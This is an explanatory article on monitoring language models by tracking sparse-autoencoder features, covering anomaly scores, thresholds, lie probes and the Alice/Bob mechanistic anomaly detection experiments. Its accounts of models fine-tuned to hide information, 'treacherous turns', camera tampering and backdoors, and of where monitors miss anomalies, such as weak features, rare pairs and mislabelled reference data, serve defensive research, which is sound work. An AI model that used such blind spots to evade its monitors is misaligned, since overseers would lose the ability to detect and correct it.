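# Monitoring language models for unusual learned features

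## What is being watched, and what counts as unusual?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Researchers can break activations into thousands or millions of simpler components, called features, without specifying beforehand what the components should represent. In feature monitoring, an operator records which features are active while the model does ordinary work, and treats a departure from that record as a warning. The method is appealing because nobody has to guess in advance what might go wrong.

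### Why neurons are a poor thing to watch

Neurons, the units whose outputs make up an activation in many layers, are the simplest things to watch, but they are hard to interpret because a neuron often has no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. An alarm tied to it would go off constantly, and an operator who investigated one of the alarms would learn very little.

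One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at once. Bricken and colleagues also give an example in which a neuron that responds to two features yields a lower loss even without superposition. In the example, a single neuron either fires or doesn't, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each determine the next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both features.

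### From an activation to features and back

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $D$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write a common version like this:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})\big)$$

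$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The top line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from $\mathbf{x}$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per feature. This gives each feature a number that measures how strongly the activation points in the direction of its row. TopK sets all but the $K$ largest numbers to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. This produces $\mathbf{z}$, the list of feature values. A feature fires when its value is above zero. The bottom line is the decoder. Each feature has a direction (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), and the decoder adds up the directions of the firing features, weighted by their values, to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original activation.

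Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared reconstruction error, $\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\rVert^2$. Another version replaces TopK with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$, added to the error, which pushes most feature values to zero. Some such constraint is essential because $M$ is usually much larger than $D$, so an unconstrained network could just copy $\mathbf{x}$. Bricken and colleagues used the penalty to train dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). According to the abstract of the later posting under the same title (2026), the largest dictionary had 34 million features.

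Peng and colleagues list "Byzantine art was mainly found in the Roman Empire" among the texts for a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire". Each token has its own activation, which goes through the SAE separately, so this worked example follows only the last token, "Empire". Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two invented ones. Let $D = 2$, $M = 3$ and $K = 1$, with no offsets, and let the three features be "Byzantine Empire", "rabbit" and "two-digit numbers", with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) that the encoder and decoder share. Suppose the activation is (2, 0.3). The encoder computes 2.0, −0.74 and −1.26 for the three features. Because $K = 1$, the SAE keeps only the largest value, so $\mathbf{z}$ = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). The lost 0.3 is the reconstruction error, about 2% of the activation's squared length.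 Sparsity allows the SAE to distinguish three features in only two dimensions.

Features are labeled afterwards, typically by another language model that reads the texts on which a feature has high values and proposes a description. Some descriptions are mundane, such as "Something that ends in 'it'", and a feature may not match any human concept. Monitoring doesn't require labels, at least until somebody has to investigate an alarm.

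### Unsupervised features and supervised probes

This method is strictly unsupervised because the SAE is trained only on activations. Nobody labels texts as dangerous or specifies deception or sabotage as something to find. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks that start from a known concept from tasks that aim to find a concept nobody specified. They accept that simple classifiers have beaten SAEs at detecting known concepts, but argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown ones.

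A probe belongs firmly with the known concepts. It is a small classifier that reads activations and looks for one thing. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, compute a score

$$s = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}/\kappa + b$$

from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer, where $\kappa$ is a fixed scale. Training leaves the language model alone and fits only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, so that $s$ comes out high on transcripts with the label "falsehood" and low on the others. Somebody therefore has to supply falsehoods. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), existing lie probes get them from simple true and false statements, from role-play scenarios, or from paired honest and dishonest replies to the same request.

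Probes trained to detect lies can do worse when the real lie differs from the training lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The probes scored 0.91 and 0.87 on models instructed to lie. Both fell to 0.75 on models that the researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a model that treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. The two declines seem to have different causes. When the researchers produced the gender behaviour by instruction instead of fine-tuning, the probe that had scored 0.87 scored 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The other probe did poorly either way, so it probably never covered that style of lie.

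An AUROC of 0.75 is still better than chance, and the fine-tuned models all derive from two closely related base models, so the size of the fall may differ in other models. The dependence on labelled examples is clear, though. Feature monitoring avoids it, but an alarm indicates only that something is new or odd, not whether it is bad.

### The camera and the diamond

The idea of raising an alarm over unusual inner workings, whatever they may be, has a name, mechanistic anomaly detection. It goes back to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano posted in November 2022. (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting out of a model what it has worked out internally.)

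In Christiano's example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show over the next hour in a vault that holds a diamond. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to be there. The predicted pictures can be identical. Christiano proposes collecting cases in which the diamond stayed in place, finding the explanation for the model's predictions in those cases, and checking whether that explanation still applies to each new input. If the normal explanation is that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms, it no longer applies when a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames of video, even though the video looks the same.

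Something similar happened in an OpenAI experiment that Neyman recalls in *Heuristic Arguments*. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball, and the arm ended up in front of the camera in a position that only looked like a grasp. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a case built deliberately in language models. The team fine-tuned models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule is sometimes right, so the same correct answer can come from either process, and the detector has to identify which one produced it.

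Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, whereas Christiano wanted to find inputs that the model handles in a strange way. A model might process a bizarre input normally, or a dull one abnormally. The case that worries people most is a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to act against the people overseeing it. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, says the purpose of the whole research direction is to give early warning of such turns. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, brought the idea closer to interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Jenner argues that flagging an output produced for "unusual reasons" doesn't require a human to understand the reasons.

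It does require some definition of a reason, and Christiano wrote that his group did not yet have an adequate one. Feature monitoring instead uses the set of firing features as a convenient but rough stand-in. It is rough because an SAE describes the activation at one place in the network, while the unusual step may happen elsewhere, and because a feature can fire without affecting the output.

### Four ways to be unusual

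To judge whether a feature's activity is unusual, an operator needs reference data, the inputs they take as normal and on which they measure ordinary feature activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) continued the Alice and Bob work with a narrow reference set that contained only easy questions, only Alice-like behaviour, and only four Alice-like names. The choice of reference data greatly affects what looks unusual. If the data contain no Korean, for example, a feature for Korean text will look unusual the first time a customer writes in Korean.

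The clearest departure from such a baseline is when a feature fires that never fired in the reference data. Johnston and colleagues count how many such features fire on an input. They call this count L0 distance, though "novelty count" describes it better. Its appeal is simplicity, since it only requires knowing whether each feature fired in the reference data.

A feature that is rare in the reference data may also fire often in one answer. Suppose a feature fires on one in 100,000 reference tokens, then on 40 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. The novelty count stays at zero because the feature isn't new. To catch this, an operator has to compare firing rates or feature values. One of Johnston and colleagues' scores compares values using a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the reference data, scaled by how much the data vary in each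 direction. Their version treats the features as independent.

A monitor that makes that independence assumption cannot detect familiar features firing in an unfamiliar combination. Features for tax law and for nursery rhymes might both be common and yet never have fired together. Tracking pairs directly takes a lot of computation and memory, because a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tests a less demanding method on image classifiers. It compares a picture's feature values with the average values for the class that the classifier has chosen. If the classifier calls a picture a dog but its features mostly belong with boats, the picture gets a low similarity and is treated as unfamiliar. On one classifier, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.92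 across eight sets of images with unfamiliar subjects, against 0.89 for the best of seven other methods. On a second classifier, it was barely ahead. Averages also don't record which features occur together, so the method would miss a dog picture that combines two features that are each common in dog pictures but have never appeared in the same one. These results come from image classifiers, so they aren't evidence about language models.

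Finally, the dictionary may reconstruct the activation badly. If the activation in the toy example above changes from (2, 0.3) to (−2, 0), the encoder computes −2, 1 and 1, and TopK keeps one of the two equal values. The decoder's squared error is then three quarters of the activation's squared length, compared with 2% before. The feature list still looks normal, with one familiar feature firing at a moderate value. The reconstruction error is the only sign that the activation points in a direction the dictionary lacks. Because every dictionary leaves some error on ordinary text too, it is again useful to compare the error with that on the reference data.

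### One model or two

An operator can look for these events in two situations. In the first, the model stays fixed and each new input is checked as it arrives. Christiano discusses this situation for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. He expects detecting a backdoor this way to be "radically easier" than finding one in a model "at rest", where the examiner has the model but not the triggering input.

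In the second situation, developers have trained the model further and want to know what the training changed, which is generally called model diffing. The baseline is the earlier version's activity on the same inputs. Because the inputs are fixed, new text can't explain why a feature newly fires. Some of the difficulty of examining a model at rest returns, though, because the comparison may show nothing if none of the chosen inputs triggers the changed behaviour.

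It also matters whether the SAE was trained before or after fine-tuning. Johnston and colleagues checked inputs to fixed, fine-tuned models, but they used SAEs trained on the base models, which had not yet been taught to imitate Bob. The features of such an SAE are set before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning then creates a direction that none of them represents, the change can show up only through those existing features or as a rise in reconstruction error.

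## How are feature activations turned into an alarm?

Before monitoring begins, the operator runs the reference data through the model and the SAE and records how each feature behaves. The operator then scores new inputs against these records. Choices at each step can change which inputs a person reviews.

### Choosing layers and recording what is normal

An SAE reads one layer, so watching several layers requires several SAEs. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) recommend testing candidate layers on held-out data, and expect middle-to-late layers to be the most informative. This is hard to do without knowing what the anomaly will look like, because the best layer can depend on the anomaly. When Karmacharya and colleagues scored the layers of an image classifier one at a time, earlier layers were better for corrupted pictures and unfamiliar textures, while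 the final layer was best for one set of pictures of unfamiliar objects. On every set, using several layers worked better than using the final layer alone.

In practice, the choice of layer may depend on which SAEs already exist. Suresh and colleagues used a published SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. EleutherAI used layers 23 and 29 of the same model.

The operator then encodes every token of the reference data. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) call such data a trusted set and assume the defender knows the model behaves normally on it. If feature $i$ fires on $n_i$ of the $N$ reference tokens, its firing rate is $p_i = n_i/N$. Some scores also need the mean and variance of each feature's value, the typical reconstruction error, or the number of tokens on which two features fired together.

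A small set of reference data can contain nearly every feature and still leave many ordinary inputs looking novel. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) recorded which features fired at least once in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using a dictionary of 24,576 features. About 32,000 tokens of ordinary English activated 24,121 of them, and increasing the sample to 200,000 tokens added only 278 more. Yet the share of new English inputs that fired some unrecorded feature fell from 33% to 1.2%, so about 1% of the dictionary had caused nearly all the apparent novelty. The larger sample left only 177 features unrecorded, so with a small dictionary and a lot of reference data, there may be few features left that could trigger an alarm.

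### What counts as firing

A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest values, so the number of firing features is $K$ on almost any token and doesn't help distinguish strange tokens from ordinary ones. Suresh and colleagues wanted to use this number, so they restricted their experiments to SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, which lets it vary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal instead counted the encoder's nonzero outputs before the TopK step.

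The novelty count still works with TopK because it depends on which features fire, not how many. But TopK limits how many features can fire on each token. If $K$ is 64, a new feature with the 65th largest value doesn't fire. If a token needs only ten features to describe it, the other 54 can be weak ones, and one of those may be new.

An operator can ignore weak activations by requiring a feature's value to exceed some threshold $\theta$ instead of zero. The same $\theta$ has to apply to the reference data, so raising it removes some novelty alarms and creates others. Suppose a feature's highest value in the reference data is 0.2, reached on three tokens. With $\theta = 0$, the feature counts as already seen and can never raise the novelty count. With $\theta = 0.5$, it counts as never seen, so a new input that drives it to 3.0 is novel. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mention the similar option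 of treating a feature as known only if its firing rate in the reference data exceeds a minimum.

### The scores

Let $A$ be the set of features that fire on a token. In symbols, the novelty count is

$$\text{novelty} = \big|\{\, i \in A : p_i = 0 \,\}\big|$$

This count ignores features that are rare but not new, whereas summed surprisal treats rarity as a matter of degree:

$$\text{surprisal} = \sum_{i \in A} -\ln p_i$$

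A feature that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.7, and one that fires on one token in a million adds 13.8. The logarithm would be infinite for a feature that has never fired, so the operator has to substitute a small rate, such as $1/N$. This rate is a guess, because even if the feature hasn't fired in 1,000 tokens, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%. A feature with that rate has about a 5% chance of not firing in 1,000 tokens.

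Because the sum covers only the features that fire, it misses a feature that nearly always fires and has now gone silent. If features fire independently, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of $p_i$ for the firing features and $1-p_i$ for the silent ones. Taking minus the logarithm and collecting terms gives

$$-\ln P(A) = \text{constant} + \sum_{i \in A} \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where the constant is the same for every input. A feature with a rate above one half now lowers the score when it fires, so its silence leaves the score higher. Suresh and colleagues use the same log-odds in what they call an energy score:

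$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The formula multiplies each term by the feature's value $z_i$, so a strong activation counts for more than a weak one. The other part of the formula is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training data.

The Mahalanobis distance also uses feature values. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper on the Alice and Bob models, gives the full version for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of measurements:

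$$d = \sqrt{(\mathbf{v}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{v}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average vector in the reference data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together. $\Sigma$ has an entry for every pair of features, which is too many for a large dictionary, and inverting it would require more reference tokens than features. Treating the features as independent, as Johnston and colleagues did, leaves one variance $\sigma_i^2$ per feature:

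$$d_{\text{ind}} = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(z_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

A never-seen feature has zero variance, so the formula again needs a small substitute value to avoid dividing by zero.

Relative reconstruction error concerns the part of the activation that no feature explains:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2}$$

In the earlier two-number example, the error $e$ was about 2% for the first activation and 75% for the second. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, warns against reading the error as a probability of abnormality, because a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

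Where the operator measures the error also matters. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the loss changed by 0.50 bits on English but only 0.14 bits on random tokens. The reconstruction was no better on random tokens, but the model was already guessing, so a poor reconstruction could hardly make its predictions worse. Measuring the error on the activation itself avoids this particular problem.

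None of these formulas records which features normally fire together, except the full Mahalanobis distance, and that is impractical for a large dictionary. A pair score can compare the number of joint firings in the reference data, $n_{ij}$, with the number that independence predicts, $N p_i p_j$. One simple form takes the most surprising pair on the token:

$$\text{pair} = \max_{i,j \in A,\; i \neq j} \; \ln\frac{N p_i p_j + 1}{n_{ij} + 1}$$

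Adding 1 to both counts keeps the score finite when two features never fired together. The score is zero if a pair fired together as often as expected and positive if it fired together less often. A token with 64 firing features has 2,016 pairs, which is few enough to look up. The operator needs to store joint counts only for pairs that occurred.

### Four features and three inputs

Suppose an operator has recorded four features over 1,000 reference tokens. Feature f1 fired at a rate of 0.5, f2 at 0.1 and f3 at 0.01, while f4 never fired and gets a substitute rate of 0.001. Three new single-token inputs arrive. Input A fires f1 and f4, B fires f1 and f3, and C fires f1 and f2.

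For A, the surprisal is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.001, or 0.7 + 6.9 = 7.6. To keep the Mahalanobis distance simple, suppose a feature's value is 1 whenever it fires. Its mean is then $p$ and its variance $p(1-p)$, and a firing feature adds $(1-p)/p$ to the squared distance. Suppose also that f1 and f3 fired together on five reference tokens, as expected if they were independent, but that f1 and f2 never did, although independence would predict 50 such tokens.

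| Input | Features that fire | Novelty count | Surprisal | Independent Mahalanobis distance | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | f1, f4 | 1 | 7.6 | 31.6 | 0 |
| B | f1, f3 | 0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 0 |
| C | f1, f2 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Only A has a nonzero novelty count. Surprisal and the Mahalanobis distance both rank B between A and C, because f3 is rare but not new. Both rank C as the most ordinary, and only the pair score identifies it as unusual. If tokens were independent draws, the chance of seeing no joint firings when 50 were expected would be about 5 in 10²³, so their absence is almost certainly not due to chance.

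For rarer features, never seeing two fire together is much weaker evidence. If f2 and f3 were independent, they would fire together on average once in 1,000 tokens, and a sample of that size would have a 37% chance of containing no joint firing. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together only about once in 100 million tokens. A pair score is therefore informative only for fairly common features, unless the operator merges features into groups or collects far more reference data.

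Surprisal and the Mahalanobis distance can rank inputs differently, although they agree in the example. Suppose one token fires ten features with a rate of 0.1 each, and another fires a single feature with a rate of 0.01. The ten moderately rare features add 23.0 to the surprisal and the single rare one adds 4.6. In the squared Mahalanobis distance, the ten add 90 and the single one adds 99. An operator worried about one very rare feature would prefer the distance, and one worried about a build-up of slightly odd features would prefer surprisal. However, surprisal can exaggerate such a build-up, because if two features nearly always fire together, it counts what is effectively one event twice.

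Suresh and colleagues found that scores could disagree on real text too. They trained a small model on simple stories without typos, then tested it on stories with typos added. The correlation between their energy score and the Mahalanobis distance was close to zero (−0.07) when 20% of the words had typos, and rose to 0.66 when 80% did. Using several scores may therefore catch more anomalies, but also raise more harmless alarms.

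### From tokens and layers to one number

All these formulas apply to one token at one layer, while an operator usually wants to know whether a whole answer deserves attention. Averaging over tokens is simple but can hide a brief event. If 999 tokens have a surprisal of 3.0 and one has 7.6, the average is 3.005.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's measurements on Gemma-2B show this effect. When they gave the model random tokens instead of English, the mean number of nonzero encoder outputs rose only from 60 to 78, but the maximum rose from 237 to 3,840. An operator who looked only at the mean would have missed how extreme a few of the values were.

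Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution. But a long text has more chances than a short one to contain a high-scoring token, so the operator should either set separate thresholds for different lengths or cut texts into pieces of equal length. A compromise is to average only the few highest-scoring tokens. For the novelty count, the operator must also decide whether a new feature that fires on 40 tokens counts once or 40 times. Counting it once measures how many new features appeared, while counting every token measures how persistent they were.

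Some monitors use the features at only one token position. To study jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Suresh and colleagues examined the features on the final token of the prompt. This takes little compute and can be done before the model starts to answer, but it misses any feature that fires only earlier in the prompt or during the answer.

Scores also have to be pooled across layers. Karmacharya and colleagues compute a similarity score at each layer and average the results, which is reasonable because the similarities are all on the same scale. Surprisal scores are harder to average because layers with more firing features tend to have higher sums. An operator can correct for this by subtracting each layer's average score on normal data and dividing by its standard deviation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* instead joins measurements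 from all layers into one vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. Its measurements are probe outputs rather than SAE features, so the vector is short enough to use a full covariance matrix. This approach can detect an unusual combination of values that look ordinary at each layer separately, which averaging cannot do. Other scores measure how features change from one layer to the next.

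Reference data often contain several kinds of text, and pooling them into one average can cause problems. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found a similar problem with images, using a method that doesn't involve SAEs. The method makes small random changes to the model's parameters and measures whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted samples. By default they average the resulting correlations over the whole trusted set, but for image classification they got better results by averaging within each class and taking the highest class average. A normal picture of a plane should resemble other pictures of planes, even if it has little in common with pictures of frogs. An operator whose reference data mix legal documents with computer code could similarly keep a separate record for each and score an input against the closer one.

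### Setting the threshold

A score becomes an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which the operator should set on normal data that was not used to build the record. Every reference text has a novelty count of zero, because any feature that fired in the reference data counts as known. A count of 1 would therefore look extraordinary if the threshold were set on those texts, even if one in three new, harmless texts reaches it.

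One common method is to take the mean score on normal data and add some number of standard deviations. Suresh and colleagues tried several values with their story model, using texts with typos in 80% of the words:

| Threshold | Typo-filled texts flagged | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | 100% | 29.7% |
| Mean + 1 | 100% | 14.8% |
| Mean + 2 | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| Mean + 3 | 88.6% | 0.2% |

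A threshold of two standard deviations gave the best overall accuracy here, but Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the type and intensity of the shift. An operator who doesn't know what anomaly to expect can't find it in advance and can only choose a threshold by deciding how many harmless alarms to accept.

The shares of clean texts flagged are close to what a bell curve would predict, so setting the threshold in standard deviations worked well for this score. A novelty count is usually zero with an occasional high value, which is nothing like a bell curve. For scores like this, a percentile of the held-out normal scores is a safer threshold. About one normal text in a hundred will exceed the 99th percentile. The held-out set must be large enough to estimate the chosen percentile, and 100 texts are too few for the 99.9th.

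Fixing the share of normal inputs that pass also gives a more concrete measure of performance than AUROC. When Karmacharya and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal pictures passed, 26% of the unfamiliar pictures passed too, even on the classifier where their detector's average AUROC was 0.92.

Thresholds don't transfer well between models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest an alarm whenever more than 500 features are active, which they say could detect every such "sparsity violation" with almost no false positives on natural text. On Gemma-2B, 500 is above the highest count they saw for English (237) or computer code (382). But random tokens had a mean count of 78 and a standard deviation of 94, which means no more than about 5% of the counts can exceed 500, whatever their distribution, so the rule detects extreme counts rather than random text in general. On GPT-2 Small it would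 have detected nothing, because the highest count on random tokens was 419.

### What the reviewer receives

An alarm is useful only if somebody can investigate it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect flagged cases to be examined further with interpretability methods. Johnston and colleagues, who consider alarms on training examples, also allow for discarding a flagged example.

When a case goes to a human reviewer, the monitor can supply the text, the token and layer where the score was highest, and the features responsible. Surprisal makes those features easy to identify because it is a sum of one term per feature. On input A, f4 contributed 6.9 of the 7.6. The squared Mahalanobis distance also splits this way if the features are independent, and a pair score identifies two features that don't normally fire together. Reconstruction error tells the reviewer much less because it measures what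 the features failed to explain.

Feature names such as "f4" are meaningless on their own, so the reviewer also needs examples and a label. For each feature, Karmacharya and colleagues collected the 25 training images with the highest values and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, describe what the images had in common. When the monitored model is a language model, the examples are text. A reviewer who sees 25 passages about medieval coins, with the label "medieval coins", can quickly decide whether the feature makes sense in the flagged answer.

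A never-seen feature has no example passages in the reference data, because any passage that activated it would have made it a known feature. Examples have to come from elsewhere, usually the SAE's training data. The Llama SAE that Suresh and colleagues used, for instance, was trained on a large public collection of chatbot conversations. A company whose reference data are its own customers' messages could search that public collection for passages that activate the feature.

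SAEs often contain dead features, which never fire on the training data and so have no examples there for a reviewer to consult. Karmacharya and colleagues note that dead features also reduce the number of concepts available for labelling. If one does fire during monitoring, the reviewer has only the flagged input to go on, so these alarms may be the hardest to explain even though the features behind them are the most clearly new.

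If the reviewer decides that an alarm was harmless, the operator can add the text to the reference data so that the same feature doesn't cause another novelty alarm. But if the reviewer was wrong and abnormal behaviour produced the text, its features will now count as known, and the novelty count will stay at zero the next time they fire.

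## Do never-seen features reveal changed behaviour in tests?

Johnston and colleagues ran the most direct test of the novelty count and presented it as a poster at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The count was almost perfect on arithmetic but no better than guessing on every other kind of question. On three of those other tasks, the model had never learned the odd behaviour, so there was nothing to detect, but the count also missed the behaviour on two tasks where the model had learned it.

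### The Alice and Bob questions

The questions come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. Each task consists of questions with two possible answers, and each question has a correct label and a second label produced by a faulty rule. Three of the tasks matter most here:

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept the sum if its first digit is one too high |
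| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Say yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Say positive if the review contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

For example, a model answering as Bob should reply "True" to "12 + 14 = 36" and "False" to "12 + 14 = 26". The two rules agree on some other questions. Alice and Bob both answer "no" for a town of 20,000 people in Norway, but for a town of the same size in Brazil, Alice answers "no" and Bob answers "yes".

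The original study used only two names, Alice and Bob. Detectors built on the outputs of supervised probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.94, but Johnston and colleagues suspected that these detectors were partly just picking up the name. They therefore made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations did no better on any task except modular addition, and much worse on many, so their suspicion was probably right.

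The team then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task, using all the names and difficulty levels. The reference data came from only the easiest quarter of the questions, with correct answers and four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector would give the Bob questions higher scores than the Alice questions, even though both differ from the reference data in difficulty and name.

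For the novelty count, the team used TopK SAEs for layers 23 and 29 of base Llama. They had no SAE for Mistral, so all the evidence about features comes from one model. Because the SAEs predate the fine-tuning, a never-seen feature in this test is one the base model already had but that did not activate on the easy Alice questions. The test therefore measures whether Bob's rule makes the model use existing features that easy, honest answers don't need.

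### Two very different groups of tasks

On Llama, the novelty count had a mean AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.729 for the Mahalanobis distance that treats features as independent and 0.741 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, without an SAE. The local outlier factor on raw activations was the best of the simple methods, at 0.762. This method compares how isolated a new activation is with how isolated its nearest neighbours in the reference data are.

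The table gives the scores for each task after the team combined the layers. The last two rows are averages of the rows above, and they hide almost all the interesting differences between tasks.

| Task | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? | Novelty count | Independent Mahalanobis | Raw Mahalanobis | Raw local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
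| Multiplication | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Population | Yes | 0.481 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.454 | 0.432 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Natural language inference | No | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | No | 0.455 | 0.393 | 0.365 | 0.572 |
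| Mean of all ten | | 0.737 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| Mean of the seven learned | | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.843 |

The five arithmetic tasks have an average novelty score of 0.997 and the other five average 0.477, and no single task scores near the overall average of 0.737. Scoring the two layers separately and averaging the results barely changes the scores, giving 0.998 for addition, 0.482 for Population and 0.468 for Sentiment.

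The published means match the average over all ten tasks, including the three on which Llama didn't learn Bob's rule. The model wasn't behaving anomalously on those three, so a score near 0.5 on Hemisphere (whether a city lies in the Northern hemisphere) doesn't count as a missed anomaly. Leaving them out raises the novelty count's mean score to 0.846 and removes the local outlier factor's lead, much of which came from those tasks. The four methods' means then lie within 0.014 of each other, and seven tasks are far too few to rank them on a difference that small. If anything, the comparison is slightly unfair to the SAE, because the team had SAE features for fewer layers than it had raw activations for.

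Johnston and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the novelty count and the raw Mahalanobis distance, and conclude that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. The correlation is between AUROCs, with one point for each combination of task and layer, so it shows that the two methods succeed on the same tasks but not that they flag the same questions. When both methods have AUROCs near 1.0 on one half of the tasks and near 0.5 on the other, the correlation will be very high even if their scores are unrelated within each half. Among the five tasks without arithmetic, the combined scores in the table correlate at only about 0.5, although with five points this could easily be noise.

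Still, on these tasks, looking for never-seen features didn't detect any changed behaviour that a simple distance on raw activations missed.

### Why Population and Sentiment are difficult

The design is difficult for a method that counts new features. In Population, harder questions are about smaller cities, so the reference data cover well-known places and the test data cover obscure ones. The correct answer also changes, from "yes" for every easy question to "no" for every hard Alice question. A feature for some small region, or for a negative answer, may never activate in the reference data and then activate on both Alice and Bob questions.

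Such harmless novelty can easily hide a real signal. Suppose the number of new features that fire because of the town has a standard deviation of 3 across questions, and Bob's rule always adds exactly one more. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, the AUROC will be only about 0.59. The extra feature always fires, but the count doesn't distinguish it from the features that fired because of the town.

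The shift in cities and answers can't fully explain the Population result, because the same shift applied to Mistral. The local outlier factor reached 0.987 on Mistral, compared with 0.581 on Llama. Something about how Llama processed the Bob questions made them harder to distinguish.

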